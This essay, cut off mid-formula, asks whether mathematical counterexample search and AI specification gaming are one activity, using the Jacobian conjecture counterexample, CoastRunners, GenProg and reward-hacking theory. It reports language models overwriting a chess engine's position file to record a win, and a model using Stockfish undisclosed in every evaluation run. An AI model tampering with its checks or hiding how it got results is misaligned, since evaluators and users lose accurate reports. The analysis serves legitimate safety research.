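# Are counterexample search and specification gaming the same optimization activity?

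## What are counterexample search and specification gaming?

Mathematicians often come to believe that every object of some kind has a certain property long before anyone can prove it. An unproven statement like this is called a conjecture, and it is refuted by a single counterexample, which is an object of that kind without the property. Counterexample search is the attempt to find such an object, by hand or by computer. Specification gaming is a term from artificial intelligence research for when a system does exactly what its instructions reward but not what the people who wrote them wanted. It is usually a fault to repair, whereas a counterexample is a result that mathematicians can publish. But both come from searching a huge number of possibilities for one that passes a test, which is why one might suspect they are the same activity.

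### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map is a rule that sends each point of space to a point, where each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones, a sum of terms such as $3x^2y$. Some polynomial maps have an inverse, a second polynomial map that puts every point back. A map that sends two different points to the same place has no inverse, because no map could send that place back to both points. If a standard calculation called the Jacobian determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible within some small region around that point.

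In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is that it must. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, restates it as the claim that a polynomial map reversible in every small region is reversible as a whole. Stephen Smale put the problem on a 1998 list for the coming century, and several people announced proofs that contained subtle errors, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. It was difficult to find a polynomial map that has a constant non-zero determinant and also sends different points to the same point, though it is easy to write down a map with either property alone.

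On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a map with both properties on X. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem. The map sends the point $(x,y,z)$ to the point with coordinates

$$(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),$$
$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.$$

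The Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, yet the three points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all go to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. School arithmetic confirms this. At the first point, $x$ and $y$ are zero, so only the lone $z$ remains. At the second, $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, so the first coordinate is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$, and the other two coordinates cancel to zero in the same way. Checking the determinant takes longer but is just as mechanical. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by the next morning someone had checked the result in Lean, software that verifies every step of a formal proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently in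 a second system, Isabelle.

A three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. As *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains, adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in each of those dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Tao calculates how hard it would have been to find the map by blind search. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could in principle have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (the post prints 1,299, but its own formula gives 1,329), all of which must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 adjustable coefficients, or 360 for the three polynomials together. With far more conditions than unknowns, one would expect no interesting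 solution. Trying maps one by one is hopeless too, because even if each of the 360 coefficients could take only two values, there would be more than $10^{108}$ maps to try. Alpöge's map has just 16 terms when multiplied out, but nobody knew beforehand which terms they would be.

No machine can check every polynomial, so something narrowed the search, whether Alpöge's prompts, the model's knowledge of algebra or both. This counts against the deflationary reading that Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, offered in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, which was that there are many polynomials and people struggle to check them all, while machines do not. The prompts were not public in the days after the announcement, and in September van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, still found it unclear how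 Alpöge had arrived at the map.

Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, therefore looked for a route that needs no AI. No component of an invertible map can be a product of two simpler polynomials, so he chose a third component that does factor, $x+x^2y+x^3z = x(1+xy+x^2z)$. Any two other components that make the determinant a non-zero constant then complete a counterexample, without a search for colliding points. He kept these two as simple as possible in $z$, writing them as $a+bz$ and $c+dz$, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are unknown polynomials in $x$ and $y$. The determinant is then a quadratic in $z$ whose $z^2$ and $z$ terms must vanish. Eliminating the $z^2$ term suggests $b=u^3$ and $d=xu^2$ for some polynomial $u$. Eliminating the $z$ term leads to $u=1+\lambda xy$, with $a$ and $c$ built from low-degree polynomials in $u$. Only three unknown numbers remain, and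 requiring the rest of the determinant to be constant fixes them, with $\lambda=-\tfrac23$. The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

Wherever the equations left a choice, van den Essen took the simplest option. This was a heavily guided search, with guesses and checks. It also relied on hindsight, since the idea of a third component that factors came from Alpöge's answer. The reconstruction shows that a short guided path exists, but not that the model took it.

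An explanation of why the map works came only after the check. Tao's version multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so once the scale of the factors is fixed, three different pairs give the same product. But if the linear factor's root is distinct from the other two, a small change cannot swap it with either of them, so near any given pair the product determines its factors. The map is therefore reversible in every small region but three-to-one overall, which is the combination Keller's question was about. The construction must still be cut down to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why this succeeds. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

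### The boat race

Ten years earlier, OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race around a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the others. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race.

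The trained program instead steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The program still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, without needing to finish the race.

### The loop they share

Without their subject matter, the two cases reduce to a short loop: propose a candidate, check it, keep what scores well, repeat. A candidate is anything the search puts forward, here a polynomial map or a run of the boat. The checker is the procedure that accepts, rejects or scores it. For the map this is the calculation of the determinant and of the three image points; for the boat it is the game's score counter. (How closely Fable's own work followed the loop is not on record, but van den Essen's chain of trial choices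 and equations does follow it.)

The specification is the task as written down and enforced by the checker, and the intent is what the people who set the task wanted. In CoastRunners, the specification was to collect points and the intent was to win a race. The lagoon run is a loophole, a candidate that passes the checker but doesn't satisfy the intent. For the Jacobian conjecture, the specification and the intent are almost the same, because a map with a constant non-zero determinant that sends two points to the same point is a counterexample. The counterexample is correct, but some people had hoped to learn more than whether the conjecture was true. Blumberg complained that Smale wanted the problem solved for what a solution might reveal about the structure of nature, and that this one reveals next to nothing.

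The "keep and repeat" part of the loop comes in different forms. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. Each lap of the lagoon brought points, so training strengthened the steering that led to another lap. Evolutionary search instead takes a population of candidates and repeatedly varies the best ones, scores the variants and keeps the best of those. Someone looking for a Jacobian counterexample this way could start from maps that merge points, score each by how many unwanted terms its determinant still has, and alter the ones with the fewest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs this kind of loop on computer programs, with a language model writing the variants.

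Loopholes turn up under both methods, so the boat's behaviour is not unique to reinforcement learning. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a 2022 paper, discusses the boat alongside an electronic circuit that was supposed to evolve into an oscillator, which produces a regular signal, but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Both methods involve search pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high scores, whether through the number of candidates tried, the rounds of selection or the amount of training.

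### The flip side of ingenuity

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known statement of the link. Its subtitle calls specification gaming "the flip side of AI ingenuity". Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples, including the boat. In another example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

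Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether the flipped block is a good result depends on what one is trying to build. Someone designing a learning algorithm wants it to reach any objective it is given, so finding a new way to earn the reward is a good sign, but it is a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks. They blame the specification, not the algorithm. They contrast this case with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. The rules of Go define winning completely, so an unexpected way to win was a discovery. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, ordered by how correct the specification was, and add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

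Stronger search algorithms should need better specifications. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and produce something close to the intended behaviour, while a strong one would find the loophole.

The post does not discuss mathematics, and it relies on examples that people collected because they were striking, so they are weak evidence of how often gaming happens. But the Jacobian counterexample fits naturally at Move 37's end of the spectrum, and there the post seems to overstate the lack of an objective test, because the definition of a counterexample provides one. Krakovna and colleagues also warn of reward tampering, in which a system changes the checker itself, for instance by taking over the computer that stores its reward. This fits the Jacobian case less well, because no choice of polynomials changes the rules of algebra that people use to check them.

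### Three versions of the thesis

"The same activity" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The claim of form is that a loophole and a counterexample have the same logical shape, because each is a single object that refutes a general statement. A loophole refutes the statement "whatever the checker accepts is what we wanted". Cases where nobody can say whether a candidate violates the intent would count against the claim, because a statement without a definite meaning has no definite counterexamples. It would also count against the claim if important kinds of gaming, perhaps tampering, did not consist of finding an object.

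The process claim is that the same search produces discoveries or loopholes, depending on how well the specification captures the intent. It would count against this claim if loopholes required a different kind of search than discoveries do, or if a stronger search with the same flawed checker found more discoveries but no more loopholes.

The claim of disposition is that training a model for one of these activities also trains it for the other. The boat program can't test this because it played only one game. General-purpose models can, because they work on open problems (in May 2026 one from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in the plane) and also write software and run errands for their users. If such models became better at finding counterexamples without cheating more elsewhere, that would be evidence against the claim. If developers could train away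 the cheating without weakening the models' mathematics, the claim would be false.

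## Is a loophole a kind of counterexample?

The claim of form, that a loophole and a counterexample have the same logical shape, needs very little notation. For any candidate $x$, write $C(x)$ for "the checker accepts $x$" and $I(x)$ for "$x$ does what the people who set the task intended". Anyone who relies on a checker is assuming that

$$\text{for every } x,\ C(x) \text{ implies } I(x).$$

The Jacobian conjecture has the same logical form. The conjecture is that every polynomial map with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge's map is a counterexample because it has such a determinant but no polynomial inverse. Similarly, a loophole is an $x$ for which $C(x)$ holds and $I(x)$ does not, so it refutes the checker's underlying assumption that $C(x)$ implies $I(x)$ for every $x$.

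*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which measures gaming in language models, uses nearly the same definition. It counts a high-scoring action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it.

### An empty list in perfect order

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. They test it on a few lists, checking that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. Given $[3,1,2]$, a correct program returns $[1,2,3]$ and passes. But a program that always returns an empty list also passes, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. This second program is a candidate $x$ for which $C(x)$ is true and $I(x)$ is false.

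*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a trial of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. GenProg scores each variant of a program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and tests that checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg repaired the program by making it return an empty list every time.

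An obvious fix is to require an output as long as the input, but then $[0,0,0]$ passes for any three-item list. If the output must also contain the same values as the input, a program can still turn $[2,1,2]$ into $[1,1,2]$. The condition matches the definition of sorting only when each value must appear as often in the output as in the input. Even then, the tests cover a limited number of lists, so a program that memorised the answers for those lists would pass. These are all clearly loopholes, because sorting has an exact definition.

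The mistake can also lie in the words "for every $x$". Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a bug in the simulator made possible. The designers had assumed a narrower range of movements than the simulator allowed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the two specify the task together. A designer could stop the sliding by penalising it in the reward or by fixing the simulator. Until then, the sliding robot is a counterexample whether the designer blames the reward or the simulator.

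### Two different targets

Someone looking for a Jacobian counterexample tests for both the constant determinant and the missing inverse. GenProg tested only $C$. Its score did not measure whether the program sorted anything, so the search was not directed at refuting the assumption behind the tests, and it arrived at the empty list because that was an easy way to pass them.

A single search can find one kind of counterexample without the other. A program looking for counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture might use a checker that rounds its numbers, and so return a map whose determinant is only almost constant. That map is a loophole. It refutes the claim that whatever this checker accepts is a counterexample to the conjecture, but it has no bearing on the conjecture itself. A mathematical search aims to refute the conjecture, whereas gaming refutes a background assumption about the checker.

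Engineers search for loopholes directly when they want to repair a specification. But a checker for "$C(x)$ and not $I(x)$" has to test $I(x)$, and if that were easy, the designers would probably have made it part of $C$. This is a practical difference from the Jacobian case, where school arithmetic can confirm that two points map to the same point.

The shared form is also a fairly weak connection. A kettle that passes the factory's inspection and then fails to boil water is a counterexample to "every kettle that passes inspection works", though nobody searched for it. Almost any expectation that turns out wrong has a counterexample in this sense. Discoveries and loopholes could therefore share this form even if they came from quite different kinds of search.

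Psychologists often use "loophole" in a more demanding sense. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) describes exploiting one as using the ambiguity of language to do what someone says but not what they want. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), citing later work by Bridgers and others, says that to do this an agent has to represent its own goals, infer the other party's, notice that they conflict and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. In one example, a user asks for "some" of something, probably meaning more than one, and the model takes "some" to mean one. GenProg could do none of this, yet it found a loophole in the sense of $C$ and $I$. That sense leaves out whether the system knew what people wanted, which matters a great deal in judging whether it cheated.

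### When a checker gives scores

The CoastRunners boat had a score but no pass mark, so "the checker accepts $x$" doesn't quite describe its case. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of reward hacking that applies to scores. The definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a stochastic one can choose at random with fixed probabilities.

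Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under another. (Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.) One function is the true reward, which expresses what people want, and the other is the proxy that they use in training. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

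$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the canonical definition of reward hacking.

This is still a counterexample, but to a statement about comparisons: "if the proxy ranks one policy above another, the true reward does not rank it below the other". A pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders refutes this statement, even if neither policy is bad.

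Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, while the true reward ranks it below, by 1 to 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Any set of rooms the proxy ranks higher than another contains at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so the kitchen's 1 point can at most make their true rewards equal.

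That second result depends on the robot following a fixed list of rooms. Suppose it instead tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This policy earns ½ on average under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The coin toss scores higher than cleaning the kitchen under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so the pair is now hackable.

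Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general for environments with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable relative to the set of all stochastic policies, then either one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first possibility, but the theorem allows both.) So a useful proxy is always hackable if it is simpler than the true reward, meaning that it gives equal value to some policies that the true reward distinguishes.

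The proof relies on the fact that average reward is a weighted sum. A policy takes each action in each state some average number of times, called its visit counts, and its value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, with later visits discounted. A stochastic policy can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits by making small changes to its action probabilities. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

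Ignoring policies that training is unlikely to produce does not necessarily avoid this. The theorem still holds when only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones are considered, because small shifts remain possible in both cases. Restricting the policies to a finite set, such as all the deterministic ones, does help. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

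That guarantees only that some such proxy exists, and a designer may well write a different one. Suppose the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy gives 1 point for each. This pair is unhackable for fixed lists of rooms. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, higher than cleaning the kitchen alone. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restricts the set of policies much further, proving unhackability relative to just two, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

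A mathematician generally doesn't know in advance whether a conjecture has a counterexample. For rewards over all stochastic policies, there is one in every interesting case, by the theorem. But the definition counts disagreements that nobody would worry about. Skalse and colleagues, who call it "arguably too strict", give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, so the two rewards would count as hackable, but training on dishes would be very unlikely to find it. They also point out that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. A counterexample can likewise go undiscovered for a long time, as happened with the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years.

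### When a candidate changes its checker

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, asked language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models overwrote the file that stored the position with a position they were winning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the game without being prompted to, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

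A mathematician can't do anything like this to a polynomial. Whether an overwritten position counts as a loophole depends on what $C$ means. If $C(x)$ means "the rules of chess, applied to the moves actually played, give a win", the model failed the check and forged the result. If $C(x)$ means "the computer records a win", the model passed. The second meaning is more useful because people rely on the recorded result. Under that meaning, the candidate is the model's whole sequence of actions, including the overwriting, and this single object satisfies $C$ but not $I$. Tampering therefore fits the claim of form, provided that $C$ describes what the machine records. Skalse and colleagues similarly treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and other gaming imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state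 it evaluates included the effects of tampering.

Cases where a system changes the intent are harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages traffic and nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The users get what they now want. The nudging is a loophole by their original preferences but may not be by their new ones. The notation $I(x)$ is for an intent that stays the same whichever $x$ the system chooses, but here the system's choice changes the intent.

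### Disputes about intent

Often the intent isn't written down, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a candidate violates it. Researchers can avoid this by designing a test where the answer is clear. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong output. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes them all must have a fault. The models could see the expected and actual outputs after each attempt, and in the default version they could decline to submit anything if they noticed a mistake. This design removes most of the doubt about $I(x)$, but it requires planting the loophole in advance.

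In another of their tests, no single act shows gaming. A model answers customers' questions and should then send each customer a link for rating its service. It could raise its ratings by leaving out the link when a customer is hostile. But it might omit the link by mistake in any one conversation, so the researchers compare how often hostile and friendly customers don't get it. The counterexample, if there is one, is the model's policy as a whole. This is consistent with the definition from Skalse and colleagues, though a policy is less like a single object that anyone can inspect.

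Vague instructions can also produce the opposite error, where the checker rejects something that satisfies the intent. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists 18 problems in the rules of an evaluation where AI agents serve airline and retail customers. In 17 of them, the rules were ambiguous or did not cover the case, so the answer key could require one of several valid readings and count a defensible action as an error. In the other, the answer key required something that the rules forbade on any reading, so a correct refusal counted as a failure. An evaluator who saw only the failing scores would blame the agents for these errors. The paper calls the 17 ambiguities loopholes, but in the notation here they are potential counterexamples to the converse, "$I(x)$ implies $C(x)$".

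The same doubt arises about a chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test by Dean Valentine (not the Palisade one). The prompt told Astra that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" against the best current algorithms. In each run, Astra played one game as White by typing moves into a script. A win scored 1, and a draw, a loss or an unfinished game scored 0. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed in its final output that it had used Stockfish.

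Hoang wondered whether "your ability" might reasonably include the available tools, especially for a model that OpenAI had trained to use tools. So Hoang linked the phrase to a short file that defined it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. In five runs with the definition, Astra read the file first, never used Stockfish and lost every game. The scoring had not changed, so Astra gave up a nearly certain point each time.

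Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings three times each and ran the five most promising ones ten more times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" in the prompt, with no linked file, led to engine use in one of ten runs. Three linked definitions that each mentioned only reasoning led to no engine use in 30 runs in total. A file that said "Your own knowledge" led to engine use in three of ten runs.

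Five runs are enough to show that the definition changed Astra's behaviour. If it had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the five runs with the definition were the only five in which Astra didn't use the engine. But five runs are too few to estimate how often Astra would still use the engine when given the definition. Even if it did so 45 percent of the time, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of not using it in five runs in a row. The later runs make such a high rate unlikely for the similar wordings. The difference between "reasoning" and "knowledge" could easily be due to chance, though, and Hoang tested only one model on one task.

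The runs also don't settle why Astra changed. It may have misread "your ability", or it may have understood the phrase all along and taken the linked file as a sign that the testers cared about it and would check. Astra's silence about Stockfish doesn't show which, since a player who thinks engines are allowed may not think to mention one. Hoang concludes only that the result weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke a rule, and accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves.

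If the tester wanted Astra to choose its own moves, all 20 engine games were loopholes, whatever Astra believed. Hoang's objection is about blame, which doesn't affect whether a loophole has the form of a counterexample. That claim about form is in doubt only if the tester had no definite view about engines, since $I(x)$ would then be neither true nor false for those games.

In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that a system that needs such precise wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try many phrasings to see which worked, but someone using AI for a practical task has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. His safety point seems right to me, and it is compatible with Hoang's. Astra may have misread the prompt, but a user who got 20 misreadings out of 20 would still have a serious problem.

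### Lakatos and the monsters

Mathematicians have had similar disputes. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described one in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), an imaginary classroom discussion whose footnotes trace most of the arguments to real mathematicians. The class is studying polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. According to Euler's formula, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2 for every polyhedron. For a cube this is $8-12+6=2$. The teacher has offered a proof that involves removing one face, stretching the rest flat, dividing it into triangles and taking these away one at a time.

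A student called Alpha then proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside. Every count doubles, so the total is 4. Another student, Delta, replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron. Nobody had defined "polyhedron", so Delta defines it as a surface made of polygons. Alpha answers with two pyramids joined along an edge, for which the total is 3. Delta adds a condition to exclude those too. Alpha asks sarcastically why Delta doesn't define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. The teacher objects that it can eliminate any counterexample, and remarks that "refutation by counterexamples depends on the meaning of the terms in question".

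A third student, Rho, keeps the awkward object but describes it differently. A certain star-shaped solid has 12 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces if each five-pointed star counts as a face, which gives $-6$. Rho instead sees 60 triangular faces, with 90 edges and 32 vertices, which gives 2. Someone who says that Stockfish was part of Astra's ability is likewise keeping the game but redescribing it so that it satisfies the intent. Alpha's sarcastic definition would correspond to saying that the designers wanted whatever scores well, which makes loopholes impossible.

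Mathematics can have unsettled meanings too, so they don't sharply separate it from gaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) summarises his view that mathematical concepts often start out vague and become precise through argument over proofs and counterexamples. But the teacher in Lakatos's dialogue adds that this is mainly true of young theories. By 2026 "polynomial", "determinant" and "inverse" had exact meanings, and Alpöge's map left no room to reinterpret them. Disputes about what a prompt meant are more like the early arguments about polyhedra.

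Instead of explaining a counterexample away, one can repair the statement. The philosopher Gregory Currie writes Lakatos's conjecture as "for all $x$, $Px$ implies $Qx$" and the repaired version as "for all $x$, $P'x$ implies $Qx$", where $P'$ is a new condition. Replacing a faulty checker $C$ with a better one $C'$ has the same form, as when the sorting tests began to count how often each value appeared.

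Lakatos's students disagree about how to choose the new condition. Beta retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher objects that this may exclude many solids that satisfy the formula, and that Beta still can't be sure of having excluded every exception. A checker can likewise reject legitimate solutions and still miss some loopholes.

The teacher prefers to find the step of the proof that failed and make it a condition. The hollow cube fails at the first step because it can't be stretched flat after losing a face, so the statement should cover only solids that can. Alpha then puts a small cube on top of a larger one. This solid can be stretched flat, but its total is $16-24+11=3$. It fails at the second step because the face around the base of the small cube is a ring, and one cut across a ring doesn't divide it in two. The teacher adds the condition that any such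 cut across a face must divide it in two.

This method needs a proof, even a faulty one. Designers of rewards and tests seldom have any proof that $C$ implies $I$, so a loophole shows them that their assumption was false but not which step to correct. Usually they can only exclude the loophole they found, as Beta did with each new exception, and hope there are no others.

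## When does a longer search return loopholes instead of discoveries?

A loophole that nobody has excluded matters only if the search finds it. Under the claim of process, the same search produces discoveries or loopholes, so we should compare how often it finds each. For the simplest kind of search, this comparison requires only two numbers.

Suppose a program proposes candidates at random, each independently of the last. Let $g$ be the chance that a candidate truly succeeds and $h$ the chance that it passes by a loophole, and assume that the checker never rejects a true success. The share of loopholes among the accepted candidates is then

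$$\frac{h}{g+h}.$$

The number of candidates tried, $n$, does not appear in this formula. It affects only the chance that the checker accepts any candidate, which is $1-(1-g-h)^n$.

If one candidate in 10,000 is a loophole and one in 100 truly succeeds, about 1 percent of the accepted candidates are loopholes. If only one in 10 million truly succeeds, 99.9 percent of the accepted candidates are loopholes, even though the checker is no worse. On this harder problem, a search that stops after 1,000 candidates will probably return nothing, while one that continues to 100,000 will almost certainly return a loophole.

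If a conjecture is true, $g$ is zero and every counterexample the checker accepts is an error, like the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture discussed in a later section. If $h$ is zero, every accepted candidate is genuine, even when genuine ones are rare. Alpöge's map is close to this second case. Such maps must be extremely rare among polynomial maps, but their rarity is no reason to doubt this one, because a false counterexample is very unlikely to pass the same arithmetic check.

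### Easy and hard problems together

Usually nobody knows $g$ in advance, and a search covers many problems of varying difficulty. In that case, the length of the search does affect the overall share of loopholes. Suppose half the problems are like the easy case above and half like the hard one, and the search stops working on a problem as soon as the checker accepts a candidate.

| Maximum attempts per problem | Easy problems with an accepted answer | Hard problems with an accepted answer | Loopholes among all accepted answers |
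|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100 | 64% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

The share of passing answers that are loopholes stays the same within each kind of problem. But the easy problems soon get passing answers, so further attempts go to the hard ones, where nearly everything that passes is a loophole. An answer that passes late is therefore more likely to be a loophole than one that passes early. With these numbers, the chance is 2 percent for an answer that passes on the first attempt and above 99 percent for one that passes only after 1,000 rejections.

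Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They had language models write short Python functions repeatedly until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much larger set on the functions that passed. The proportion that failed the larger set rose with the number of attempts, because the models had solved the easy tasks within the first few. If a faulty function does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing is free. Weaker models also passed with faulty functions more often than stronger ones, as expected if they have a lower $g$.

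Most of the faults that Stroebl and colleagues describe were ordinary mistakes, such as mishandling an empty list. These count as loopholes in the sense of $C$ and $I$, and the formula applies to them even though nothing suggests that the models were trying to trick the tests.

Mathematical answers show a similar effect. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that some solutions pass automatic marking but fail marking by hand, however many solutions the model samples. These false positives are more common on harder benchmarks.

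The formula also treats every candidate as equally expensive, which is generous to honest work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents hours, reports that attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as much text as honest runs on the same task. If an attempt at a loophole costs a tenth as much, a fixed budget buys ten times as many, which has the same effect on the share as making $h$ ten times larger. (None of the exploits in that benchmark earned any reward, so there the effective $h$ was zero.)

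### Adding a second checker

An obvious remedy is to check the accepted candidates again in a different way. If the second checker passes every true success but only a fraction $q$ of the loopholes, the share becomes

$$\frac{qh}{g+qh}.$$

When $q$ is 1 in 1,000, the share of surviving results that are loopholes falls from 99.9 percent to 50 percent in the hard case. A third checker would lower it to 0.1 percent, provided that it catches 999 in 1,000 of the loopholes that passed the first two.

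That condition is hard to meet. For example, two sets of tests written by the same programmer may both leave out empty lists. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used three methods to detect cheating by coding agents: a language model as judge, extra tests that the agents couldn't see, and checks for edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added very little.

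Independence also fails if the second checker helps to guide the search. Suppose 1,000 equally common kinds of loophole pass the first checker, and only one of them also passes the second. A search guided only by the first checker proposes all 1,000 kinds equally often, and the second checker rejects 999 of them. But a search guided by both checkers drops those 999 kinds and keeps varying the one that works. Soon nearly every loophole it proposes passes the second checker, so $q$ is close to 1 and the second check no longer helps. It is therefore safer to use one checker only after the search ends. Even this protection weakens if people repeatedly adjust the search after seeing the final results, because they are then selecting for loopholes that pass the final checker.

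### When the search learns

Random proposals leave $h$ where it was. Reinforcement learning changes it, because the model proposes more of whatever earned reward. Consider a model with two strategies, honest work and a single loophole. At each training step, the probability $p$ of each strategy changes according to

$$p \;\to\; p\,e^{\eta r},$$

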